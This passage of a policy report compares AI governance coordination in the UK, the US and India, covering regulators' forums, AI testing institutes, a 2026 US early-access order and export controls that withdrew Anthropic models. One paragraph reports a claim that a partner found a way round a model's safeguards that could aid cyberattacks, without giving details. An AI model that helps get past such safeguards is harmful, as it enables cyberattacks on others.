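The forum's 2026/27 plan includes research on consumers' attitudes to AI risks, a review of regulatory measures for managing those risks, and a Research Lab to coordinate the members' research (DRCF, 2026). On 30 June 2026 the forum asked for public comments on the first two. It allowed two months for comments on regulatory measures but only three days for those on consumers' attitudes (Regulation Tomorrow, *DRCF publishes call for input in relation to consumer interest and AI*, 2026). The members have also compared how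 they use generative AI in their own work (SCL, *DRCF shares insights about innovating with generative AI*, 2026).

The forum is small, which makes discussion easier but leaves out many regulators. For example, a company selling a mental health chatbot may need an answer from the medicines regulator, which is not a member. The forum also cannot overrule its members. If the data protection regulator wanted a bank to delete records that the FCA wanted it to keep, the two could write joint guidance, but each would still have to follow its own statutes. Other laws restrict what confidential information the regulators can share.

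In December 2021 a House of Lords committee recommended giving the forum a statutory basis, but it remains voluntary. No one appears to have independently evaluated how often the forum has changed a member's decision. Its publications show that the regulators work together regularly, but not that a company would get the same answer from each.

### The UK AI Security Institute and the missing bill

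The UK AI Security Institute is part of the same technology department as the central function. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its researchers test advanced models, sometimes before release, for dangers such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Developers provide access voluntarily, and the institute cannot delay a release. Its American counterpart receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

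The British government has wavered over whether to put any of this into law. In July 2024 the new Labour government promised to seek legislation that would place requirements on developers of "the most powerful AI models", as the law firm Taylor Wessing reported in *UK AI, data and cybersecurity legislation announced in King's Speech* (2024). Its next legislative programme, announced on 13 May 2026, contained no AI bill, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026).

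The programme instead puts AI measures into other bills. One would allow regulatory sandboxes for new products, including AI. Another would create a legal framework for police use of facial recognition, as the law firm DLA Piper's *UK the King's Speech 2026 cybersecurity at the forefront* (2026) explains. Neither would create general duties for the developers of the most powerful models.

### Who coordinates AI policy in Washington

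On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI, and he had already ordered the executive branch to use it, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, but accounts differ on who runs it with him. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates competition and consumer protection. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office, as co-chair. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

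The force has 120 days to do its work, or until early February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. It plans to consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Kupor told Curi that the force might recommend dividing AI regulation among federal agencies, which would be much like India's approach.

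Several other bodies have a part in AI policy:

| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | Advises the president on science; the closest American counterpart to India's PSA |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House |
| Office of Management and Budget and its council of chief AI officers | Coordinate how agencies buy and use AI themselves |
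| National Security Agency (NSA) | Decides which models fall under the June 2026 early-access order |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, in the Commerce Department | Administers export controls |
| Commerce's testing centre, known until recently as CAISI | Tests AI models and works on standards |

The council of AI officers can help the tax agency and the veterans' department, for example, agree on how to check a chatbot before buying it, but it does not regulate the company that makes the chatbot.

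The factions within the administration matter at least as much as the formal roles. Curi reports that Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, have encouraged some oversight. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon worry that rules would slow model development or reduce competition. Kupor played down the split, saying everyone agreed the country had to win. Clayton has to produce one policy from these positions, and his experience coordinating rival intelligence agencies may help.

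#### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The centre, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have given it models to test before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank.

The administration hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is now the acting director. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

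In November, ABC News reported that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, citing two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press. Critics fear that political staff could suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and attention. Both could happen, but if the centre publishes nothing, outsiders can't check whether anyone has softened a finding. India's AISI could avoid this problem by routinely publishing its test results from the start.

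### The June order on early access to models

Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", meaning models with advanced cyberattack and cyberdefence abilities. The three bodies had to consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, but did not need its agreement.

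The process has three main steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is covered. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, using a classified set of tests.
2. The developer of a covered model gives the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The government and the developer choose those partners together. They might include companies that run critical infrastructure and could use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems.

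The 30 days therefore end with the release to selected partners, and the public may have to wait longer.

The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for a model. Trump could set tasks and deadlines for his own departments, but he needed a statute to impose such a requirement on companies. The order invokes no statute for this purpose, and courts would quickly have blocked a permit system without one, according to an article in Just Security, a law and policy journal.

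### The export-control letter to Anthropic

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department restricted models another way. It sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

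The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the most likely source of the power, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Under the act's regulations, the department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The regulations also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

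Commerce had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and the legal argument for doing so is uncertain. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the rules best fit a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. But Fable 5's customers receive only its answers, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Export controls have traditionally not covered remote use of American software, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend them. According to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, Trump's officials had also rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list.

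The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The government published no evidence, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

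The controls did not last long:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump's order creates a voluntary framework and rules out using it for licensing |
| 12 June | Commerce sends its letter, and Anthropic withdraws both models |
| Late June | Commerce allows named partners to use Mythos 5 without a licence |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request |
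| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both Anthropic models |
| 8 July | Axios reports that OpenAI has approval for a broad release of GPT-5.6 |
| 1 August | Deadline for the voluntary framework, which officials meet |

Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* quotes the letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restored the partners' access to the model. The letter removed the need for a licence to "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" it. These terms come from export control law, so they support the lawyers' guess about the first letter.

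### Is the American system voluntary?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that a developer that refuses a "voluntary" request risks a compulsory order. It argues that OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic when it agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later. It also warns that a president could secretly favour a friendly company, or give political allies early access to a powerful model before an election.

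OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since it had an interest in good relations with the government and the delay was short. But the company presented the restriction as the government's request, and its chief executive called it "bad news". The government had a lot of leverage because it could withdraw a competitor's product in an evening, even if it never mentioned that power.

The think tank accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to impose such restrictions, with disclosure and court review. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a process. He notes that only days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block dangerous models, though with protections against political favouritism.

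Kupor told Curi that the administration wants to avoid fixed rules because a law based on today's knowledge could quickly become out of date and have unintended consequences. It would rather rely on outside audits and reports to companies' boards, which he thinks carry serious consequences under securities law. A company that misled investors about its safety work might face a lawsuit, but this would do little to help a hospital that had already been attacked.

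### Speed and consistency

The American arrangement is the fastest. One department took two leading models offline in an evening, and three others met a 60-day deadline for a new framework. An executive order helps because the president can set the same deadline for several departments and dismiss officials who ignore it. MeitY's office memorandum has much less authority, because MeitY cannot give the finance ministry a deadline. A cabinet decision would be a closer Indian equivalent to an executive order.

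The US approach has been inconsistent. The administration ruled out licensing under its framework, imposed a licence requirement on one company ten days later and lifted it 18 days after that. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the approach "volatile". By mid-June, Axios' *AI+ Government* had described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. The change of policy in late June may have been sensible if Anthropic had fixed the flaw, but other developers needed to know what would lead the administration to send another letter.

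Publishing the framework would help. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or when companies would use it. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that it was still unpublished in September. Keeping the cyber tests secret makes sense because attackers could learn from them, but that reason does not apply to the rules on who decides, how long a review takes and how a company can appeal.

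The division of work has also been hard to follow. The June order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA the lead, but Curi's sources told her in October that the Commerce Department managed the model reviews, which had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This may work well, since Commerce already had a testing centre and relationships with the companies, but a developer reading the order would go to the wrong department.

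Coordination in Britain is slower than in the United States and has changed less. Britain's voluntary forum has lasted through several changes of prime minister, which suggests that a coordinating body can survive without a statute if its members find it useful. But the forum has never had to decide within hours whether to withdraw a model. The leading AI companies are based in the United States, so its government faces emergencies that British regulators mostly don't, which partly explains why it coordinates faster.

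India had a small version of the American experience in March 2024, when MeitY required permission for untested models and dropped the requirement two weeks later. MeitY already has a clearer legal power for emergencies than the one Commerce used. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act lets the government block public access to online material on grounds such as national security, and MeitY used it in June 2020 to ban TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps. It could probably also use it to block a dangerous chatbot. A committee with members from the law, home and broadcasting ministries and CERT-In normally reviews blocking requests, but in an emergency MeitY can act first and consult the committee afterwards. Blocking orders are confidential, like the American letter.

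### Regulators inside or outside the group

Regulators run the British forum, whereas the AIGEG has none as members. The American force falls in between, if Ruberry is right that the FTC's chairman helps to lead it. But the FTC is now less independent of the White House than British regulators are of ministers. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent regulators, including the FTC, to submit their significant rules for White House review. Including a regulator is less useful if it has to agree with the other members.

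The British model protects regulators' independence better because no minister chairs the meetings. It also brings together the people who handle complaints and inspect companies, who are most likely to notice when two rules conflict. But regulators cannot change the law or spend public money on a new programme, so the government still needs its own coordinating group.

India could have both. The Reserve Bank, SEBI, the Competition Commission and TRAI could set up a forum by agreement, without waiting for MeitY to add them to the AIGEG. The Reserve Bank already discusses the most advanced models with an inter-regulatory forum, so the new forum would extend an existing practice in finance. The Data Protection Board could join as an observer, as the FCA first did in Britain, and become a full member when its main powers begin in May 2027. The forum could start by giving banks joint guidance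 on how to test a lending model for caste bias without breaking data protection law.
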